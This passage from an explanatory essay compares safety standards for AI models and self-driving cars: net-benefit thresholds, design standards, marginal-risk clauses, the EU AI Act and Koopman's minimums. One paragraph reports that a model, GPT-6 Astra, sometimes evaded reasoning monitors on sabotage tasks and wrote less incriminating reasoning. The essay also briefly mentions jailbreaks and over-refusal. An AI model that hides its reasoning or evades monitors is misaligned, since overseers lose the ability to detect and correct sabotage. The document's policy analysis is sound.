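which means that x must be more than one-third. The developer would need to know what millions of people would have done without the model, and the answer would differ between countries with free health care and those without it.

There is no past record of the most serious harms to use for comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on events that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year; if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is 0.1. A few years without a disaster would be consistent with both estimates, so two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is a net benefit.

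### Flaws that no developer has solved

A design standard does not depend on these estimates, but all general-purpose models share flaws that make it hard to meet. They sometimes invent facts because they are trained to produce plausible text, which can be false. People can also get past their safeguards with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, but does not claim that it resists them all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also does not guarantee that its safeguards against weapons misuse will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

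Nobody knows how to eliminate invented facts or jailbreaks, and either can occur in almost any conversation, so a developer cannot avoid them by limiting the situations in which a model is used. A strict design standard would therefore bar every general-purpose model. Its supporters could instead excuse these flaws as unavoidable, as they excuse the limited range of a car's sensors, but the standard would then not cover two of the best-known dangers.

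Requiring developers to remove known flaws before release is more useful for narrower flaws. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and a regulator could reasonably forbid release until the model resists all of them. Someone could still find a new jailbreak the next day. Stricter safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a biology student's homework question, although OpenAI reports that Astra improved both at resisting jailbreaks and at avoiding such refusals.

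Astra also had a flaw that was worse than in its predecessor. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out before they act, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected, it sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI still released Astra, judging it less likely overall to break safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. GAMAB would permit a worse flaw in a model that is safer overall. A design standard would have required a specific remedy for the evasion, and OpenAI did add monitoring whenever customers' versions of Astra use tools.

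### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic also compare their models with other technology. "Marginal risk" is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools or rival models. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's policy takes as its baseline a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

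OpenAI may release a model at the High level only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A clause on marginal risk lets it lower that requirement if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

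Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In its current policy, in effect since July, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

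This reasoning is most persuasive for misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions from one model, a second model that gives them may add little danger. The reasoning doesn't work for accidents, because they add up. Two fleets of cars with the same fault kill more people than one, and an AI agent that deletes a customer's files harms that customer whether or not a rival's agent would have done the same.

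Even for misuse, each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing risk of a catastrophe. If ten models in a row each add the full 10 percent, the risk becomes

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times

what it was at the start, and every release has passed. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed, because the total increase would have reached 21 percent.

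The 2021 and 2023 baselines therefore prevent this drift when the two companies decide how dangerous a model's abilities are, but not when OpenAI decides how strong its safeguards must be, because its safety advisers then consider the risk from other companies' models. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could conclude that attackers would simply use the rival's model and lower its own figure to 60 percent. A third company could then cite two poorly protected models to justify weakening its own safeguards.

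Each company might truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even if withdrawing both models would make everyone safer. Anthropic's regular risk reports partly address this problem because they cover overall as well as marginal risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Readers could see the overall risk rising, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to stop.

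### The EU AI Act's risk-management duty

The EU AI Act starts with each system's hazards rather than a comparison with rivals. Its Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, which include much medical AI and software for decisions about jobs or education. General-purpose models have separate rules. Makers of high-risk systems must reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks as far as is technically feasible. According to the text on the European Commission's website, they must also test their systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and consider children and other vulnerable groups. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so the breast-screening program's better overall results would not excuse the cancers it misses in women with dense breasts.

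The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter and required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable, because a maker can always add one more safeguard. They draw their evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let device makers weigh costs in deciding how far to reduce a risk, and the standard's European version later ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where makers should stop. Some industry advice suggested putting the economic analysis in a separate document. Makers who followed it still weighed costs, but regulators were less likely to see the analysis.

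In practice, certifiers accepted "state of the art" measures as evidence that a maker had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that leading companies can lower this benchmark for commercial reasons. They cite Google's 2023 announcement that, to keep up with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to accept. A legal duty tied to industry practice could therefore weaken as competition increases, much as a marginal-risk clause can.

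They would prefer a test of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the system's usefulness. For example, turning down the power of an electrosurgical tool makes it safer, but below a certain level it stops working, so a reasonable rule would not require going that low. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, since it considers cost but favours safety. They acknowledge the most serious objection, that companies would be making value judgements about other people's rights while having a financial interest in the answer. They propose giving regulators and the people affected a say in those judgements.

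The final Act of 2024 partly accommodated them. It replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" and limited the duty to risks that a maker can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. But lawmakers dropped the European Parliament's proposals to have makers "reasonably" judge what risk is acceptable and to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. They also left out its wording on weighing safety measures against a system's benefits. It is still unclear whether cost can excuse a maker. The phrase "technically feasible" seems to require a £20 million repair even if it would prevent only one minor injury, but the word "reasonably" may excuse the maker from it. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that further guidance is needed.

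The Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, and the amending regulation followed in July 2026. It postpones the duty to reduce risks, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It does not reword the duty, so the uncertainty about cost remains. Systems already on sale when the duty takes effect will have to meet the new requirements only if their design changes significantly, which gives makers a reason to put off major repairs.

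A change that could matter more for medical AI now lets the Commission limit Article 9 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the systems and the limits. Medical device law requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio", a qualification that the Act lacks. If the Commission relies on that law, makers could weigh a safety measure against the benefits patients would lose, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted.

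The 2026 regulation also contains something close to a design standard for general-purpose models. It forbids makers to release a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The model's usefulness for other purposes is no defence. The safeguards can be imperfect if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, so the rule can apply to every image generator without banning them all. Lawmakers could write a similar rule about help with biological weapons, but a rule about invented facts would be much harder to write because a model can invent facts in an answer on any subject.

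## Standards that require both tests

Regulators can require both that a machine cause no more total harm than people do and that it have no known design flaws. A maker then could not release a self-driving car with a known flaw, even if the car killed fewer people than human drivers do.

### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Koopman and Widen call a positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient" and list five more criteria that an automated vehicle must meet. In 2026 Koopman published a revised list of eight.

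| Subject | 2024 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | No worse than people in similar cars and conditions | The same |
| Shifts of risk | No net shift onto vulnerable groups | No substantive increase for any identifiable group |
| Driving | Almost no negligent driving, and good defensive driving | Three minimums: defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's, obedience to traffic law unless a reasonable person would depart from it, and nothing that could cost a person their licence |
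| Industry safety standards | The maker follows them | The same |
| Particular dangers | No unreasonable risk from any single behaviour | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Ethics and fairness | Openness, accountability, and no shifting of blame onto a convenient human | Not a separate minimum |
| Transport as a whole | Not included | No increase in total harm from extra driving or from drawing people away from safer public transport |

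The first row is a net-benefit threshold with k = 1, and the row on particular dangers is close to a design standard. Some of the other rows cover harms that both tests can miss. For example, a fleet might brake so abruptly that other drivers hit it twice as often as they hit ordinary cars, even though the fleet is never legally at fault. Koopman and Widen would count those crashes against the fleet.

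A maker must meet every minimum, and far exceeding one does not make up for missing another. In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that cars that roll through stop signs cause fewer rear-end crashes and improve safety overall. They expect people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the maker had automated a traffic violation. This view treats safety as a set of limits to respect, and McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) extend it to any complex system in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*.

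Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, relies more on a single total. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), it looks for individual hazards, then adds up the risks from its hardware, software and operations and compares the sum with human crash data for similar roads. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo think nobody can yet combine such different risks into one figure. Even if Zoox can, the sum would not show whether one group of road users suffers most of the harm.

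### Satisficing

Koopman's rule that a design only has to be good enough on each count comes from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a homeowner who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it.

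Many choices involve several things with no common unit, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. Simon's rule is then that an option is satisfactory only if

Vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i

where Vᵢ is how well the option does on one count and mᵢ is the minimum for that count. If people instead added up weighted scores, a high enough salary could make up for any climate. Koopman compares his minimums to air and water: people in a sealed room who have enough air but no water gain nothing from more air. Once a design meets every minimum, he told Autonomous Vehicle International, engineers can optimise whatever they like.

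Simon's argument supports only part of this. He thought people use minimums because they lack the knowledge to calculate the best option and have no weights for comparing different merits. Koopman thinks a weighted total is the wrong method even with good weights, because it lets one group's safety concerns outweigh another's. That is a moral claim, and a theory of how people choose with limited knowledge cannot establish it.

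Simon also pointed out that his rule does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. People who find none may lower their minimums or look for more options.

### Deciding before the statistics arrive

The minimum standard for total harm is the hardest to check before release. When Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, its cars had driven about 3 million miles. American drivers would cause about 0.04 deaths on average over that distance, so the record contained almost no evidence about the cars' death rate.

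Koopman and Wagner would still allow release in such cases, on the basis of what they call a "positive trust balance". This depends on testing, engineering practice, feedback from the road and a safety culture strong enough to ensure that people act on that feedback.

In one example, a maker simulates 10 billion miles of driving and checks the simulations against 10 million miles of road tests. Its engineers also follow established software standards and avoid obvious mistakes, such as training the car on the data they will use to test it.

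Near misses are the most useful feedback because they are much more common than deaths. Suppose a fleet as safe as American drivers covers 5 million miles a week and has 100 near misses for every death. It would have about one death every 15 weeks but nearly seven near misses a week, so engineers could find a dangerous pattern much sooner from near misses than from deaths.

The weak point of these standards is safety culture, which outsiders can't easily check. Cruise gave California a misleading account of a crash, and a regulator relying on the company's promises would have learned too little. Regulators could instead require companies to submit their near-miss reports.

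A positive trust balance excuses uncertainty about undiscovered flaws, but it does not excuse known flaws. Koopman and Wagner say no developer should release a car it knows or suspects to be unacceptable and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

### Leaving the dangerous situation to people

So far, the city with 100 road deaths a year has had to choose between deploying the machine everywhere and waiting six months for the repair. Suppose now that the flaw appears only at certain junctions, and the city can keep the machine away from them. At those junctions, the machine would kill 10 people a year, all because of the flaw, while human drivers would kill 4.

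The city can leave those junctions to people until the repair is ready and let the machine do the rest of the driving. In the first six months the machine kills 25 people elsewhere and human drivers kill 2 at the junctions. The repaired machine then takes over everywhere and kills 25 in the second six months:

25 + 2 + 25 = 52

| Policy | Deaths in the first year | Of these, from the known flaw |
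|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere, repair later | 55 | 5 |
| Leave the junctions to people until the repair | 52 | 0 |
| Wait for the repair | 75 | 0 |

This policy now passes both tests, because nobody dies from the known flaw and total deaths are lower than under either of the other policies. A net-benefit threshold would still permit deployment everywhere, since 60 deaths is fewer than 100, but a city that wanted the fewest deaths would not choose that option.

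Restrictions work best when the danger can be defined by place or time, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways, and badly when the car has to recognise the danger itself. Koopman and Widen warn that software trained on too few people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A rule to avoid such workers would not help, because the car would have to recognise them first.

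A car that is suddenly outside its operating domain, perhaps because of heavy rain, also needs somewhere safe to go. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often because a car had stopped in the way. Nobody has definitively shown that these incidents harmed anyone, but they could have delayed help.

Detours also add risk. If driving around the junctions added 20 percent to the machine's mileage elsewhere, it would kill 30 people in the first six months instead of 25, as many as it would kill if the city deployed it everywhere.

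### When the two tests still conflict

Suppose people would kill 30 a year at the junctions instead of 4, with the city's total still 100. Leaving the junctions to them would then lead to 25 + 15 + 25 = 65 deaths, ten more than deploying everywhere. The design standard still requires this restriction because the machine has a known flaw at the junctions, even though people are three times as dangerous there. Someone would prefer the restriction only if they counted a death from the known flaw as at least three times as bad as any other.

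A restriction that mostly works creates a different conflict. Suppose people would kill 4 a year at the junctions, as before, but the machine avoids the junctions only 80 percent of the time. In six months, people cause 1.6 deaths there and the flaw causes one, so the year's total is 52.6. The absolute form of the design standard still forbids deployment, so the city has to wait. Waiting prevents one death from the flaw but leads to about 22 more deaths overall, and it becomes harder to justify as the restriction becomes more reliable.

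If the city can't separate the junctions from the rest of the driving at all, it must again choose between 55 deaths and 75.

### The Gain & Guard Rule

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously hurt in crashes, proposed a combined standard in *Safety First, Always*. Its "Gain & Guard Rule" requires a maker that wants full commercial deployment to show at least a tenfold reduction in death, injury and crash rates on average, and to show that its cars do no worse than people in any single operating domain. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, wants the tenfold requirement to rise towards a hundredfold in the long term.

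Under the "Guard" part of the framework, the machine would fail at the city's junctions if the regulator treated them as a separate domain, because it kills 10 people a year there and human drivers kill 4. If human drivers killed 30, the machine would pass with the same flaw. The Guard therefore sets a net-benefit threshold for each domain rather than a design standard. Another part of the framework, "The Lawful AV", is closer to a design standard because it lets regulators act against persistent illegal driving even when no crash results.

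The "Gain" part sets k at 0.1, like the strictest of the three rules that RAND compared. In *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers*, Koopman (2023) defends a margin of this size as an allowance for uncertainty. If engineers aim for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, they could overestimate its safety by a factor of ten and it would still be ten times as safe. In his 2026 list, Koopman requires only that cars be no worse than human drivers on total harm, and he uses the other minimums to cover the rest.

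Even the city's repaired machine, with 50 deaths a year, would fall far short of the Gain requirement. Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, discusses this kind of objection in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) and points out that cars two or four times as safe as people could still operate in supervised pilot stages. The repaired machine would barely qualify for the first stage. A pilot would help makers learn, but if it covered 5 percent of the city's driving, it would save two or three lives a year instead of the 50 that a citywide release would save.

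Miller also argues that the tenfold requirement is reasonable because Waymo already meets it. The figures he cites support this for crashes with serious injuries, which are 94 percent below the human rate. But Waymo's rate for all injury crashes is 82 percent lower, which makes it 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, so the rule, read literally, would keep even Waymo from full deployment.

Miller's main worry is that nobody could measure the Guard. A maker needs 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars match average American drivers. Proving this separately in ten domains would take 2.75 billion miles. He would instead judge each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving, once regulators have agreed on a common list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each.

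### Who sets the minimums

American makers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. The industry standard UL 4600 also lets the maker define "safe" in its own safety case, the structured argument that its car is fit for release. Simon's account suggests this is risky, because people who cannot find a satisfactory option tend to lower the minimum they will accept, and a maker that is losing money while it waits has a strong reason to do so.

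Koopman wants everyone affected to have a say. Favarò and colleagues expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, while Families for Safe Streets would put regulators in charge of each stage of approval. With wider participation, a group that gains nothing from the cars could demand a minimum that no design can meet.

Koopman reduces this risk by tying his minimums to human performance. Cyclists could insist on being no worse off than they are today, but not on perfect safety. But someone must still decide how large an increase in risk counts as "substantive". A regulator that lets cyclists' risk rise by 1 percent but not by 5 percent has decided how much danger they must accept for other people's benefit. Setting minimums therefore still requires weighing one group's risk against other people's benefit, which Koopman objects to in a single score, although a regulator can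 do it publicly and in advance.

### How many lives a minimum may cost

Koopman accepts that his approach may at first save "not-quite-as-many" lives as minimising deaths would. That phrase fairly describes the restriction that leads to 10 more deaths in the city, but not waiting for the repair, which would save 20 fewer lives in the first year than the 45 saved by deploying immediately.

The obvious remedy is an exception for large losses of life. Suppose the city must respect every minimum unless doing so would result in more than 15 additional deaths.

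| Case | Fewest deaths | Every minimum, no exception | Every minimum, with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People kill 4 a year at the junctions | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| People kill 30 a year at the junctions | Deploy everywhere | Restrict | Restrict, at a cost of 10 lives |
| The city cannot separate the junctions | Deploy everywhere | Wait | Deploy everywhere, because waiting would cost 20 lives |

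The exception brings back a comparison of total deaths, and the lower the city sets the limit, the less the other minimums matter. The combined standard still gives a different result from a net-benefit rule in the second case, but with a limit of 5 lives, the two would give the same result in all three cases.

Defenders can reply that the exception would put the burden of proof on the maker, as ALARP does. Under a net-benefit threshold, a maker whose machine is safer than human drivers may deploy it without looking for a safer way. With the exception, the maker must first show that it can neither remove the flaw nor keep the machine out of situations that trigger it without a large loss of life. The city could also set a deadline for the repair, so that permission to run the flawed machine did not become permanent.

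### Whether meeting every minimum means being perfect

Critics say that people who look beyond total harm are demanding perfection. Koopman replies that he sets minimums to avoid this. Under his list, a car that causes no more total harm than human drivers meets the requirement for total harm, and regulators should not hold it back for further improvement on that measure. *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* similarly accepts that if robotaxis were already 100 times as safe as people, it would be hard to justify keeping them off the road until they were 1,000 times as safe.

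This is a good answer for minimums that an ordinary careful driver could meet, but the rule against unresolved defects is more demanding. Waymo's fleet has the best published record, yet it would have failed that minimum more than once, because several of its defects led to recalls. Each time, Waymo could have met the minimum again by finishing a repair or by keeping its cars out of situations where the defect mattered, so the rule mainly requires companies to respond promptly to defects.

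Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose a regulator checks a fleet separately in 20 operating domains, and a fleet that is good enough in all of them has a 5 percent chance of failing each check through bad luck. The probability that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A rule that grounded the whole fleet after any failed check would therefore stop most good fleets. Regulators could require more data before they treat a result as a failure, or respond first with a review or a restriction in the domain where the check failed. Either change would make the standard workable, but would also keep a fleet with a real flaw on the road longer.
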